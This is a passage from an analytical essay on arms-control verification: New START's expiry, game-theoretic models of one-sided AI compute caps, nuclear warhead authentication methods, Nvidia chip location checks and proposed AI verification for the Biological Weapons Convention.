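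Rivals and partners needed different safeguards. When rivals check each other, the main danger is a false accusation, so it helped when the accused could examine the evidence or reply with its own. In the 1970s the Americans answered a Soviet question about a dismantled missile defence site in Montana with photographs from before and after the work. Euratom and ABACC needed the IAEA as an outside check because the main danger between partners is a missed violation. The superpowers managed without an outside check, but they could only bargain when they disagreed.

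Both sides also usually wanted the agreement to last. This is hard to separate from the other conditions, because governments that value an agreement are more willing to accept intrusive inspections and have less reason to cheat or make accusations based on weak evidence. The same procedures might do much less to restrain a government that would welcome the treaty's collapse.

### New START after February 2026

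Washington and Moscow paused New START inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, President Putin said Russia would return only if Britain and France joined arms control talks and the United States stopped supporting Ukraine. Russia stopped sending data and the United States did the same in response, so the war in Ukraine ended the exchange even though it had nothing to do with counting warheads.

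The United States could still watch Russian forces from a distance, and it reported no large breach of the limits. This is fairly strong evidence that there was none, because the United States would have gained by exposing one. But it also judged that Russia may have gone slightly over the warhead limit for parts of 2024. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that this estimate came from national technical means, without inspections. The Nuclear Threat Initiative says that, without access to Russian bases, the United States could not confirm Russia's compliance with that limit.

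New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons without a treaty limit for the first time since 1972. CBS News' *Last arms control treaty limiting U.S., Russian nuclear weapons expires* reported that Russia's foreign ministry said neither side was bound any longer. Later that month, an American official, Christopher Yeaw, said he knew of no informal agreement to keep to the old limits, according to the Libertarian Institute's *US Official Says No ‘Gentlemen’s Agreement’ with Russia* (2026).

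On 19 November 2026, Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reports no concrete agreement on arms control. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* adds that the leaders set no timetable for the talks and that their statement did not mention an arms reduction treaty.

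The Federation of American Scientists thinks inspectors are unlikely to return soon. It describes a proposal for states to agree to count one another's launchers and bombers with national or commercial satellites. This would resemble the monitoring of 1972, but with better cameras. Satellite images still cannot show how many warheads are inside a missile.

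## Why would caps on rivals, checked by the leader's own systems, be unstable?

Suppose the country with the most advanced AI programme wants to stop its rivals from catching up. It announces a cap on the training compute each may use. Its own AI systems sift satellite images, chip sales and records from the rivals' data centres, and it uses the results to decide who has complied. It promises to hold back too, but lets nobody inspect its own data centres. A leading company could try something similar with its competitors.

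This arrangement combines one-sided verification of the rivals with self-verification by the leader. In a harsher version, the leader promises nothing. No AI agreement works like this today, but some current ideas are close enough to make it worth examining.

An arrangement is stable if each party expects to do better by keeping to it than by cheating or leaving. One argument, though each step can be disputed, is that rivals would not expect this under caps checked by the leader's own systems. They could not see whether the leader was holding back, and they would have little reason to believe its accusations. Opening their data centres to the leader's systems would expose their secrets. The cap would also keep the leader ahead, and the leader may not honour today's promises once it is much stronger. The rivals would therefore hide their work, race or refuse to take part.

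### What a rival needs to believe

Suppose a rival gets 5 if both sides keep to the limit. It gets −10 if it complies while the leader cheats, because it then falls badly behind. If it hides a programme it gets 2, whatever the leader does, because the programme protects it but is expensive to conceal. If *q* is the rival's estimate of the chance that the leader complies, complying is worth

5 × *q* − 10 × (1 − *q*) = 15*q* − 10

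This reaches 2 only when *q* is 80 per cent. The table applies the formula to the beliefs from the missile example in the second section.

| What the rival has to go on | Its belief that the leader complies | Value of complying | Value of hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A report the leader would issue anyway | 60% | −1 | 2 |
| A report from officials who may be honest | 67% | About 0 | 2 |
| Evidence that is just good enough | 80% | 2 | 2 |
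| A pass from independent inspectors | 93% | About 4 | 2 |

A rival that has only the leader's own report hides a programme even if the leader is telling the truth. Both would have been better off if the leader had let inspectors in.

These payoffs are invented, and the result depends heavily on how bad it is to fall behind. If the rival lost 2.5 instead of 10 when the leader cheated, complying would be as good as hiding even at 60 per cent. People who think AI will spread too quickly for a lead to matter much therefore have less reason to worry about this problem than people who expect one country to pull far ahead.

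A rival may also have its own spies and satellites, so it need not rely on the leader's word. To raise its confidence that the leader is complying from 60 to 80 per cent, it needs evidence that is about 2.7 times as likely if the leader is complying as if it is cheating. A major power may be able to get such evidence. Satellite images would not show which algorithms the leader was running, but the LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that a state with spies inside the leading project would know a good deal. Smaller countries and most companies have no such spies, and they have little other evidence if the leader keeps its best models for internal use.

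### Why its accusations would carry little weight

Like the hostile rival in the missile example, the leader could gain from a false accusation, and nobody could inspect the leader in return. Much of its evidence would also come from secret intelligence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes national intelligence among six possible ways to verify rules on AI, because a state may be able to use it without anyone's permission. But it also lists a drawback, which is that third parties find such intelligence harder to verify.

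In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon describes a true warning that failed to persuade. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning did little to change the minds of German leaders, who expected "blustering" from Russia because it had reason to exaggerate its resolve, but Russia did go to war.

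A leader that expects to make many accusations has some reason to be accurate, because one exposed falsehood would weaken the others. Fearon accepts that reputation can make statements informative even when lying carries no direct penalty, provided the parties deal with each other often enough in similar circumstances. But a reputation for accuracy can form only if others eventually learn which accusations were true. Independent scientists could examine the yellow spots from Laos, but they could not easily test a claim about what a rival's chips had calculated months earlier. A leader that expects to dominate its rivals soon may also care less about its later reputation with them.

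The leader chose the software and decides which results to publish, so it could still influence verification even if, as it might argue, the software makes the judgement and has no stake in the result.

### Enough access to check, but too much to be safe

A rival that is complying could try to prove it by letting the leader's systems look more closely, but Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* why it might refuse. In their model, one state monitors another that could arm. The monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much military information that the monitoring state would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the deal.

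The first condition depends on how quickly a secret effort might succeed. Let *λ* be the chance that it succeeds in a given period, *G* what success would bring, and *k* what the effort costs. Let *S* be the most that the deal can give the state that might arm, beyond what it would get without one. It loses *S* if the other side finds out. A successful effort reveals itself, while the monitoring state detects an unsuccessful one with probability *τ*. Leaving out the discount for delay, a deal can deter cheating if

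(*λ* + *τ* × (1 − *λ*)) × *S* ≥ *λ* × *G* − *k*

Suppose *S* is 2, *G* is 5 and *k* is 0.1. If a secret effort has a 20 per cent chance of success in each period, the monitoring state must be able to detect an unsuccessful effort at least 31 per cent of the time. If the chance of success is 40 per cent, the required detection rate rises to 92 per cent.

Suppose that access good enough to detect more than 60 per cent of secret efforts also teaches the monitoring state enough to profit from an attack. If secret efforts succeed slowly, a deal is possible at any detection rate between 31 and 60 per cent, but if they succeed quickly, no deal is possible, because the monitoring state needs to detect 92 per cent and the monitored state can safely allow only 60. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that their main results also hold when both states can arm.

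Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in several historical negotiations. Between the world wars, France insisted on inspections to be sure Germany remained weaker. Britain resisted them because it feared they would expose weaknesses in its own forces. Governments could still limit large warships, which they could check by espionage. They also argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections in the 1990s because it expected the United States to use what they revealed to help overthrow Saddam Hussein.

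AI looks like a hard case by their criteria. The trade-off is worse when a weapon is small, quick to produce or similar to civilian technology, and when the sites inspectors need to see hold other secrets. The chips that train a new model can also serve ordinary customers. A single data centre may hold commercial data, government work and finished models that a visitor could steal. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) add in *Dual Use Deception* that states do not want to limit the valuable civilian uses of this kind of technology.

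Better tools could ease the trade-off. In a 2026 report on AI systems that carry out AI research, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, describes some of them, including an AI inspector that would examine confidential records, report only whether the other side had broken the agreement, and then wipe its memory. The Institute says that no technology for verifying AI agreements is mature. Until such tools exist, a rival would have to assume that the leader may see anything the leader's systems inspect.

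### The promises of a leader that keeps getting stronger

Even honest monitoring would not assure rivals of how the leader would behave once it grew stronger. A growing state and its neighbour might both prefer a lasting bargain to a war, but the growing state would have to promise not to exploit its strength later. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that both sides know this promise would be worthless once the growing state was dominant. The neighbour may therefore decide to fight while it still can.

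This can happen even if nobody is lying or especially aggressive. Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the peace it would have to accept once its rival was stronger, and need not expect the rival to attack it later. In 1914, Russia might have wanted to promise Austria-Hungary that it would not press its growing advantage in the Balkans, but Fearon argues that the promise would have been too plainly unenforceable to be worth making.

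Russia was still catching up in 1914. In the AI case, the leader is already ahead, and a cap on everyone else helps it widen its lead.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out when such a bargain fails. It does so when the shift in power is larger than the surplus that the two sides would share by keeping the peace. In his simplest case, if both sides care enough about the future, the condition for war is

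*D* × (1 − *d*) > *d*

where *D* is the rise in the growing state's chance of winning and *d* is the fraction of the prize that fighting would destroy. If a war would destroy 20 per cent, the bargain fails when *D* is more than 25 percentage points. The declining state could live with a rise in its rival's chances from 60 to 80 per cent, but not with a rise from 60 to 90.

The model is about war, but a country worried about AI has less drastic options. It could secretly build its own systems, which would also give it some protection before the shift took place. As in the model, waiting would leave it with less bargaining power.

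An agreement that restrained the leader could prevent the shift in power. Coe and Vaynman show that if monitoring were perfect and revealed nothing else of military use, states could always agree to stop arming, however tempting it was to cheat. A cap on rivals alone leaves the leader free to grow, so it cannot prevent the shift in this way.

The argument is weaker if the leader's advantage grows slowly. Powell discusses an earlier model by Fearon in which one state takes territory from another in small steps and becomes a little stronger each time. The two never fight, because each concession is too small for the weaker state to justify a war. But bargaining can break down if power jumps at some point, as it might when a state gains control of a mountain pass.

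AI systems that take over AI research might produce a jump of this kind. The Institute for Progress finds that AI systems are doing more of the research, but it finds limited evidence that this has sped up AI progress in general.

An agreement also does not fail just because one side benefits more. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that states have pursued such agreements for disarmament, stability and advantage, often all at once, as the Nixon administration did with the 1972 treaty on missile defences. But that treaty limited both superpowers, and each had satellites to check the other's compliance.

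Companies in one country, unlike states, are subject to courts and regulators. The Institute for Progress thinks the threat of legal action might already be enough to enforce limits within a country. A leading company's promise could therefore be credible to its domestic competitors, as long as the government could tell whether the company had broken it and remained strong enough to act.

### How rivals might respond

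A powerful country would probably refuse the cap outright, much as the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan. It can pay for its own chips and data centres, and it gives up little by staying outside the agreement.

A company or a smaller country that depends on the leader for chips may not be able to refuse a cap, so it would have more reason to accept in public and hide some of its work, perhaps in an allied country's data centres. If the leader announced the cap in advance, rivals could also train as many large models as possible before it took effect.

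These responses could make the leader more suspicious of all its rivals. If it discovered one hidden programme, it would have reason to demand closer access to every rival, including those that had complied. Some of them might then decide that allowing this access was no longer safe, so the arrangement could break down even if most rivals had originally meant to comply.

### An unequal treaty that has lasted

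The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty seems to contradict this argument. It came into force in 1970 and recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept international inspection of their civilian nuclear material. The five nuclear-weapon states promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but the treaty does not require them to admit inspectors. They have voluntarily let the IAEA inspect some of their civilian facilities.

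Despite these unequal terms, about 190 countries belong to the treaty, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. The treaty has had serious failures. Iraq was a member when it secretly came close to building a bomb before the Gulf War. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. Even so, most countries that could have built nuclear weapons have not done so.

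The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that unequal limits can last for decades, so inequality alone does not make a cap unstable. One difference from the imagined AI cap is that an international agency, the IAEA, does the checking instead of the leader. An American accusation against another member does not become an IAEA finding until the agency has examined the evidence, and the United States has only one vote on the agency's 35-member board. The agency's inspectors can also disagree with the American government, as they did about Iraq in 2003.

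Most members also care more about their neighbours' programmes than about the five arsenals. A country that gives up nuclear weapons wants to know that the country across the border has done the same, and the inspectors can help to check. Many members are allied with a nuclear power or receive help with civilian reactors. Their willingness to comply therefore depends much less on restraint by the five than the rival's depends on restraint by the leader in the AI example.

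The nuclear powers' advantage has also been fairly steady. They already had the bomb in 1970, and a few hundred more warheads in their arsenals would make little difference to a country that had none. But under an AI cap on its rivals, an unrestrained leader might gain new abilities every few months.

Inspections are also easier in the nuclear case. Coe and Vaynman point out that plants for producing bomb material are usually large, few and slow, so inspectors can watch them without searching many military bases. The treaty differs from the AI cap in too many ways for its survival to show how much difference an independent inspectorate makes.

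### Could the leader simply impose the cap?

A strong enough leader may not need its rivals' trust. In the earlier example, a rival that was 60 per cent sure of the leader preferred hiding, worth 2, to complying, worth −1. Suppose hiding is still worth 2 if the programme stays hidden, but severe punishment by the leader makes it worth −8 if the rival is caught. The rival would then do at least as well by complying if the leader could catch 30 per cent of hidden programmes.

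False accusations would raise the share of hidden programmes that the leader has to catch, as in the inspection game. If the leader also punished half of the rivals that complied, it would have to catch 65 per cent of hidden programmes.

Force can therefore hold a cap in place for a time. But the rival is complying only to avoid something worse, and it will want to find better hiding places or a way to strike back. The leader must also stay willing to carry out its threats. Britain and France lost that will in Germany in the 1920s. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American institute sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually slow to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. Policing a cap also costs money every year. Powell shows that a state may choose to fight when the long-term cost of deterring a rival exceeds the expected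 cost of eliminating the threat, so a leader could decide to destroy data centres rather than keep monitoring them.

### Could the leader buy consent?

A rival might accept caps more willingly if it were compensated. Coe and Vaynman's basic model supports this, because the state that gives up arming gets a better settlement in return, even though nobody inspects the other state. In their model, a deal with one-sided monitoring can work if the compensation is large enough and the monitoring does not reveal too much.

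Paying rivals to comply is difficult because a rival with a hidden programme can collect the payment too. Suppose a rival caught cheating loses both its programme and the payment and ends up with nothing. If the leader catches half of hidden programmes, a payment of 4 makes complying as good as hiding. If it catches one in five, the payment must be 13, and if it catches none, no payment is large enough.

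The rival must also believe that the payments will continue. In Powell's model, a state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to give more than it would be willing to give once it is stronger. A large payment at the start partly avoids this problem, because the leader cannot easily take it back.

Fearon notes that a rising state may even have reason to give away some of the sources of its new strength, since this could remove its rival's reason to attack. In nineteenth-century Europe, states that gained territory sometimes let others make compensating gains. An AI leader could hand over chips or copies of its models. Paid access to models in the leader's own data centres would be less reassuring, because the leader could cut it off. But chips that make the rival more secure could also help it run a hidden programme, and they would reduce the lead the cap was meant to protect.

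### Is a bad check better than none?

The Institute for Progress thinks that the United States might want an AI agreement before the necessary verification technology exists, and that intelligence agencies would then have to do much of the checking. Satellite images and chip records might reveal a very large data centre, which could be enough to deter the most obvious violations.

A weak check does harm when people rely on it too much. If a rival treated the leader's report on its own compliance as if it were a pass from an independent inspector, the rival would expect a payoff of about 4 from complying. If the chance that the leader was complying was still 60 per cent, the rival's average payoff would be −1. The rival would have done better with no report, because it would then have kept some protection of its own.

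A bad check can also take the place of a better one. A leader that already controls the verification system may see little reason to pay for inspectors who could also report on the leader. A temporary check is therefore easier to justify if the parties agree from the start when it will end and what will replace it.

### Two current positions

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a way for major powers to restrain one another without trusting each other's reports, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one country tried to build an AI system that could dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project, and the threat of sabotage might stop it from trying. The paper compares this with nuclear deterrence and says it is not calling for attacks on other countries' AI facilities.

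*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how such sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks and tampering with models to destroying data centres. It argues that the arrangement would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and was able to sabotage it.

Under mutual sabotage, unlike the imagined cap, rivals can damage the leader's projects if it breaks its promises, so they do not have to rely on those promises. But they would act on their own intelligence, with no neutral body to correct mistakes, so a false accusation could lead directly to an attack. The arrangement also depends on the same information that makes inspections dangerous in Coe and Vaynman's model, since a country that knows enough about its rival's data centres to judge compliance may also know how to disable them.

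The balance may not last. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that AI projects could become so resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage that only missile strikes could threaten them. If the leader protected its projects first, it could still sabotage its rivals after they had lost the ability to sabotage it, which would be much closer to a one-sided cap.

The Institute for Progress wants the United States to extend its lead and improve its own monitoring of other countries' computing power. It estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China and that American models are about eight months ahead. It says tighter export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment could raise the computing advantage to well over a hundred times. Combining those controls with measures to stop Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones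 might, in the best case, extend the lead to more than two years.

The monitoring would use spies, intercepted communications, satellite and infrared images, and records of chip sales, mainly to find large data centres that another country had not declared. The Institute compares this to how American intelligence agencies track nuclear material in support of the IAEA.

The Institute recommends that the United States and China prepare verification measures together and discuss whether to check each other or use outside auditors. It does not propose that American systems judge China while nobody checks the United States. *Superintelligence Strategy* does not propose a one-sided cap either, since the threat it describes applies to every major power.

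The Institute argues that a longer lead would make it easier for the United States to show restraint, because companies could move computing power from automated research to safety work without falling behind. It would also give the United States more influence in negotiations. But the same lead might worry China, which would be less able to respond if the United States later broke its word. To have both the lead and an agreement, the United States would therefore have to give China better evidence of its restraint as the gap grew.

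The Institute also doubts that the American lead would be secure. Someone could steal the most advanced American models, and the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability may be falling by a factor of ten or more each year. The Institute expects dangerous capabilities to spread widely eventually, so a cap that depended on the American lead might fail once that lead was gone.

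## Can both sides trust an instrument that one of them built?

The rivals in the previous section could not rely on the leader's software, because whoever builds an instrument could also rig it. Nuclear weapons scientists have worked on this problem since about 1990 so that inspectors can confirm that an object awaiting dismantlement is a warhead.

### What the inspector and the host each need

Suppose A promises to dismantle 100 warheads and brings B's inspectors a sealed container said to hold one. If the container held a fake, A could dismantle the fake and keep the real warhead. Warheads give off neutrons and gamma rays, so a good detector could tell the two apart, but the detector's readings would also reveal how A designs its weapons.

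A common solution is an information barrier, a closed box containing a detector and a small computer. The computer compares the readings with a standard both sides have agreed on, switches on a green or red light, and erases the readings, so nobody sees anything except the light.

B needs to confirm that the light is correct and that nobody has tampered with the equipment, a process specialists call authentication. A needs to confirm that the box cannot leak secrets, for example by storing or transmitting the readings, which is called certification. These needs conflict because B would like to take the box apart after the measurement, but A cannot let it leave the building when it might still hold secret readings.

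If the host builds the instrument and keeps it, the inspectors have little reason to trust its results. Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) quotes Alexander Glaser, who studies nuclear verification at Princeton University, as saying that a host in this position "can design a machine that always gives you a green light". Ordinary tests might not expose the cheating, because a hidden switch could force the light to turn green only after a technician entered a certain code. Until then, the instrument would work correctly on every sample the inspectors tried.

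### Spare boxes and joint designs

One safeguard is to make duplicates. Suppose A delivers ten identical boxes. B's inspectors pick one at random to measure the warhead and take the other nine home to dismantle. If A has rigged one box, the inspectors have a one in ten chance of using it and a nine in ten chance of finding it when they dismantle the others. Rigging more boxes does not help A, because the inspectors would then take at least one of them home. If B builds the boxes instead, A can choose one at random and search the spares for hidden transmitters.

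The two sides can also design the instrument together. In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA launched the Trilateral Initiative, an attempt to set up international verification of material from nuclear weapons (Shea, 2001, *Report on the Trilateral Initiative*). Technical experts from all three agreed on what the equipment had to do. According to VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, it would check for plutonium, measure the mix of plutonium isotopes, and estimate the mass, all behind an information barrier. The mix distinguishes weapon-grade plutonium, which is at least 93 per cent plutonium-239, from plutonium from ordinary reactor fuel, which contains much less of that isotope.

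An object could pass these checks without being a warhead, although a state that submitted a plain lump of weapon-grade plutonium would still be giving up bomb material. A stricter method compares the object's radiation with that of a trusted reference item. *Disarmament Hacking 2.0* (2021) describes a cheap detector of this kind, meant for researchers to experiment with and not for real inspections.

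The Trilateral Initiative ended in 2002, after the politics had changed in both countries. Scientists kept working on the equipment and demonstrated a prototype in 2009, but the IAEA never used it to inspect American or Russian weapon material.

Britain and Norway began a similar project in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and Britain could not let Norwegian inspectors learn how to make one. Engineers from the two countries designed an information barrier together, and in 2009 they rehearsed dismantling an imaginary weapon in Norway, using radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium. The Norwegians played the nuclear-armed host and the British played the inspectors, so each team had to deal with the other's usual worries.

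APS's *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* argues for joint development because inspectors who have helped to develop a simple device will find it easier to confirm that the one they are using matches the intended design. They still have to check, since a host can agree to one design and build another.

### A processor from the 1970s

Duplicates and joint designs both depend on inspectors recognising a rigged instrument when they open it. A modern processor can contain billions of transistors, and nobody can check what each of them does. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reports that researchers have found it difficult to show that a system has no hidden switches or side channels, which are unintended routes for information to escape. It also reports that no system had won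 wide acceptance after almost thirty years of work.

One prototype inspection device uses the 6502, a 1970s processor that ran early home computers and arcade games. The chip has only about 3,500 transistors, which are large enough to examine under an ordinary microscope. The engineers who designed it did not know it would be used to inspect warheads, so they had no reason to hide a switch in it that would falsify the results.

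Inspectors would still have to confirm that the chip was an old one and not a modern copy, and check the detector, the power supply and the software. But a cheat would have far fewer places to hide something in a 6502. Although the chip makes for a very limited computer, it is adequate for counting gamma rays and comparing the result with a standard.

### Measuring a warhead without recording the secret

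*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, points out that information barriers make inspection equipment more complex and therefore harder to authenticate and certify. They proposed a method that never records the secret. The idea comes from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof lets one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. They published the method in *Nature* as *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014).

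A machine fires neutrons through the warhead at a set of detectors on the far side. Thick or dense parts stop more neutrons, so the detector counts would normally form a picture of the inside. Before the inspection, and out of the inspectors' sight, the host gives each detector a starting count chosen to cancel out that picture.

Suppose a genuine warhead adds 600 counts at one detector. The host preloads that detector with 400, so it should finish at 1,000. At another detector, behind a thicker part, the warhead adds only 250, so the host preloads 750. Every detector finishes at about 1,000, so the inspectors see a uniform image.

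Suppose A substitutes a fake that adds only 500 counts at the first detector, which finishes at 900. Neutron counts vary at random, and the standard deviation around an average of 1,000 is the square root of 1,000, or about 32. A reading of 900 is therefore about three standard deviations low, and chance alone would produce a reading that low less than once in 1,000 measurements.

With hundreds of detectors, a single low reading could occur by chance, so inspectors would look for several together or measure for longer. Glaser and Goldston (2015) showed simulated results for a system that counts to 5,000. At that count, a reading 10 per cent low is about seven standard deviations from the expected value.

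The preloads have to vary at random too. If the host always preloaded exactly 400, the total would vary only as much as the warhead's own contribution. After enough measurements, the inspectors could work out from the size of the variation that the warhead was adding 600.

A could try to rescue its fake by preloading 500 instead of 400, as the table shows.

| Preload | Final count with the genuine warhead | Final count with the fake |
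|---|---|---|
| 400, the honest value | 1,000 | 900 |
| 500, chosen to suit the fake | 1,100 | 1,000 |

To prevent this, A must prepare two sets of detectors. The inspectors then decide at random which set to use on a trusted reference warhead and which to use on the item they are testing. If A has rigged one set, it escapes detection only when the inspectors use that set on the fake, which happens half the time. Its chance of escaping detection in five rounds is 1 in 32. Glaser and Goldston give the inspectors' confidence as 50 per cent after one round and 95 per cent after five.

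*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) reports a test of the method on metal objects. The detectors contain drops of liquid that turn into bubbles when neutrons strike them. Because the detectors have no electronics, the host cannot hide a program in them and the inspectors cannot use one to spy on the preload.

The method shows that two objects match, but not that either is a warhead. If the reference item were a fake, every identical fake would pass. Inspectors might therefore take the reference item from a randomly chosen missile on duty, since a state is unlikely to arm its missiles with fakes. The host also risks revealing part of the secret if a technician accidentally places the warhead slightly out of line, because the preload then no longer cancels the picture.

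In *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston acknowledged that a practical version still had to be demonstrated. *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015) describes how specialists from two American weapons laboratories worked through the procedure in September 2014. Marleau's laboratory, Sandia, later developed a version called CONFIDANTE. He told R&D World that it needs no preloaded secret and lets the inspectors make the measurement in real time. No arms control treaty uses either method yet.

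### Checking where AI chips are

The same two needs arise when a government wants to know where AI chips have gone. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but smugglers buy them through companies in other countries. American officials need to know that a chip's reported location is true, which requires authentication. The chip's owner needs to know that the check won't reveal the owner's work or let anyone switch the chip off, which requires certification. Nvidia, which supplies the chips, is an American company.

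Nvidia's checking tool, Fleet Intelligence, runs on the customer's own server. It collects readings such as temperature, power use and network delay, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026). The chip signs these readings with a digital certificate that Nvidia built in at the factory, and Nvidia's server checks the signature. World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* reports that the system has no satellite positioning or remote switch.

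The network delay gives a rough location. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a message and receives the chip's signed reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away, which rules out mainland China. A smuggler could delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but could not make it seem nearer. The method would fail if someone extracted the secret key behind the certificate and used it in another computer.

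On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out computing power on its chips) outside the United States to use the tool. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) notes that the company had not said when the rule would start, which chips it would cover, or what would happen to customers that refused. Before that, use of the tool was mostly voluntary, though Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that providers in Southeast Asia had to join to get official partner status. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia also plans physical checks at customers' buildings.

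Nvidia has a conflict of interest as a verifier because it earns money from the sales it is checking. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said there was no evidence of chips being diverted, but in early December CafeF reported that he had acknowledged some had reached China.

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make location checks compulsory. TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs* reported that the original bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on advanced chips before export. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* says it would also require manufacturers to report credible signs of diversion. The bill was not law at the start of December. The Standard's *Nvidia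 faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* says several lawmakers wanted to attach it and related proposals to the annual bill that funds the military.

The Senate has passed a different measure, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which went to the House in May 2026. It would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines their information leads to, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. A whistleblower can report things that a location check would miss, such as a Chinese company renting chips over the internet from a data centre in Malaysia where the chips are supposed to be. The Commerce Department issued rules against such remote use in mid-November, and another bill would give the department clear legal authority over it.

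### The dispute over the H20

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a less powerful chip designed for the Chinese market. A backdoor is a hidden way to get past a device's security. Weeks earlier, the American government had said it would again allow sales of the chip. The regulator pointed to American calls for tracking features but gave no technical evidence that the H20 contained a backdoor. Republic World's *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling* says that Nvidia strongly denied having backdoors, and that software experts thought Nvidia could build location checks without weakening the chips' security.

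The experts may well be right, but China could still have good reason to refuse. Suppose American chips are worth 3 units more to China than its own, and a hidden switch that shut down its data centres in a crisis would do 100 units of harm. If China thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the chips contain such a switch and that someone would use it, the expected loss is 5 units, and China should refuse the chips even if they contain no switch. It would need evidence that brought the chance below 3 per cent to accept them.

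A denial from Nvidia provides little of that evidence. The company would lose customers worldwide if anyone found a backdoor, so it has a strong reason not to build one. But if it had built a backdoor, it would still deny it, and American law might compel it to cooperate with the government in secret.

One precedent is Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than a hundred governments over several decades. In 2020 the *Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970 and rigged the machines so the agencies could read customers' messages. Many customers had chosen a Swiss supplier because Switzerland was neutral.

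Publishing the code of a location checker would let Chinese engineers examine the part that runs on their servers, but they would still have to trust the chip underneath and any later updates. The remedies from warhead inspection are hard to apply here. China could buy chips at random and take them apart, but each has tens of billions of transistors to check. A processor as simple as the 6502 would be easier to inspect, but it cannot train an AI model.

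China also had reasons to summon Nvidia that had little to do with backdoors. It wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, and an accusation against Nvidia helps with that. It was also bargaining with Washington over trade. The summons is therefore weak evidence of what Chinese engineers believed about the H20.

Even a perfect location check would verify compliance with a limit that binds China but not the United States. Making the check more accurate through better engineering would not give the party being checked a reason to want it.

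### An AI system "that everyone can trust"

Unlike a box with two lights, an AI model could compare thousands of documents, images and shipping records and assess whether a state had broken a treaty. On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectorate, by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust".

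The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* points out that Trump spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the subject, and that his administration published no document to explain it. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, reports that Russia called the idea "brilliant". He found both enthusiasm and strong scepticism among specialists, none of whom thought AI alone could fill the gap in the convention. The same equipment can make a medicine or a weapon, so even someone in the laboratory may not know which its owner intends. Fluegel thought it mattered more that an American president had spoken in favour of verification at all.

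In *How AI Can Help Enforce the Biological Weapons Convention*, Annett, Giordano and Melley (2026) welcomed the proposal as a significant milestone. Their conditions were that the systems be built for the purpose, that outsiders be able to audit the decisions, and that people oversee the systems throughout. In its study of how AI could support the convention, the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2026) also listed human oversight and confidence in the AI among the issues to settle.

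Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* proposes a narrower plan. An AI model would read states' yearly declarations under the convention, along with scientific papers, patents and purchasing records. It might flag a laboratory that suddenly stopped publishing, and a human analyst would then decide whether to ask the government for an explanation. The article suggests a one-year voluntary trial and says the AI should not decide who has complied.

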